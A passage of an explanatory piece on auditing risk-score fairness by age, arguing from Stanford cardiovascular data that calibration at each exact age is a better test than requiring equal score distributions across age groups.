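Age often predicts risk for reasons that few people dispute. Among the Stanford patients, 0.6% of those aged 40 to 54 had a cardiovascular event during follow-up, compared with 4.0% of those aged 75 or over. By the coin-toss argument, if a model is calibrated for both groups, the JSD between their scores must be at least 0.010 bits. That is twice BRIO's strictest automatic threshold, so even a perfect predictor could fail the test. Making scores similar across age groups also reduced accuracy the most in that study, even though the researchers compared only patients with the same outcome. Part of the loss may have occurred because they chose the model with the most similar distributions among those with an AUC above 0.7 in the validation data.

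A difference between age groups is also less likely than one between ethnic groups to be a lasting disadvantage, because people who live long enough pass through every age group. Even so, not every use of age is acceptable. An older patient benefits from a score that reflects a higher risk of heart disease, but a young defendant may get a longer sentence because other young people reoffend. The law may also restrict how an organisation uses age even when age predicts the outcome well, as US credit rules do for older applicants.

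For medical scores, calibration at each age therefore seems a better test than equal distributions. It needs the same care with age bins, because a model that overestimates risk at 41 and underestimates it at 54 can look perfectly calibrated for the group as a whole. The auditor should therefore plot predicted and actual risk against exact age.
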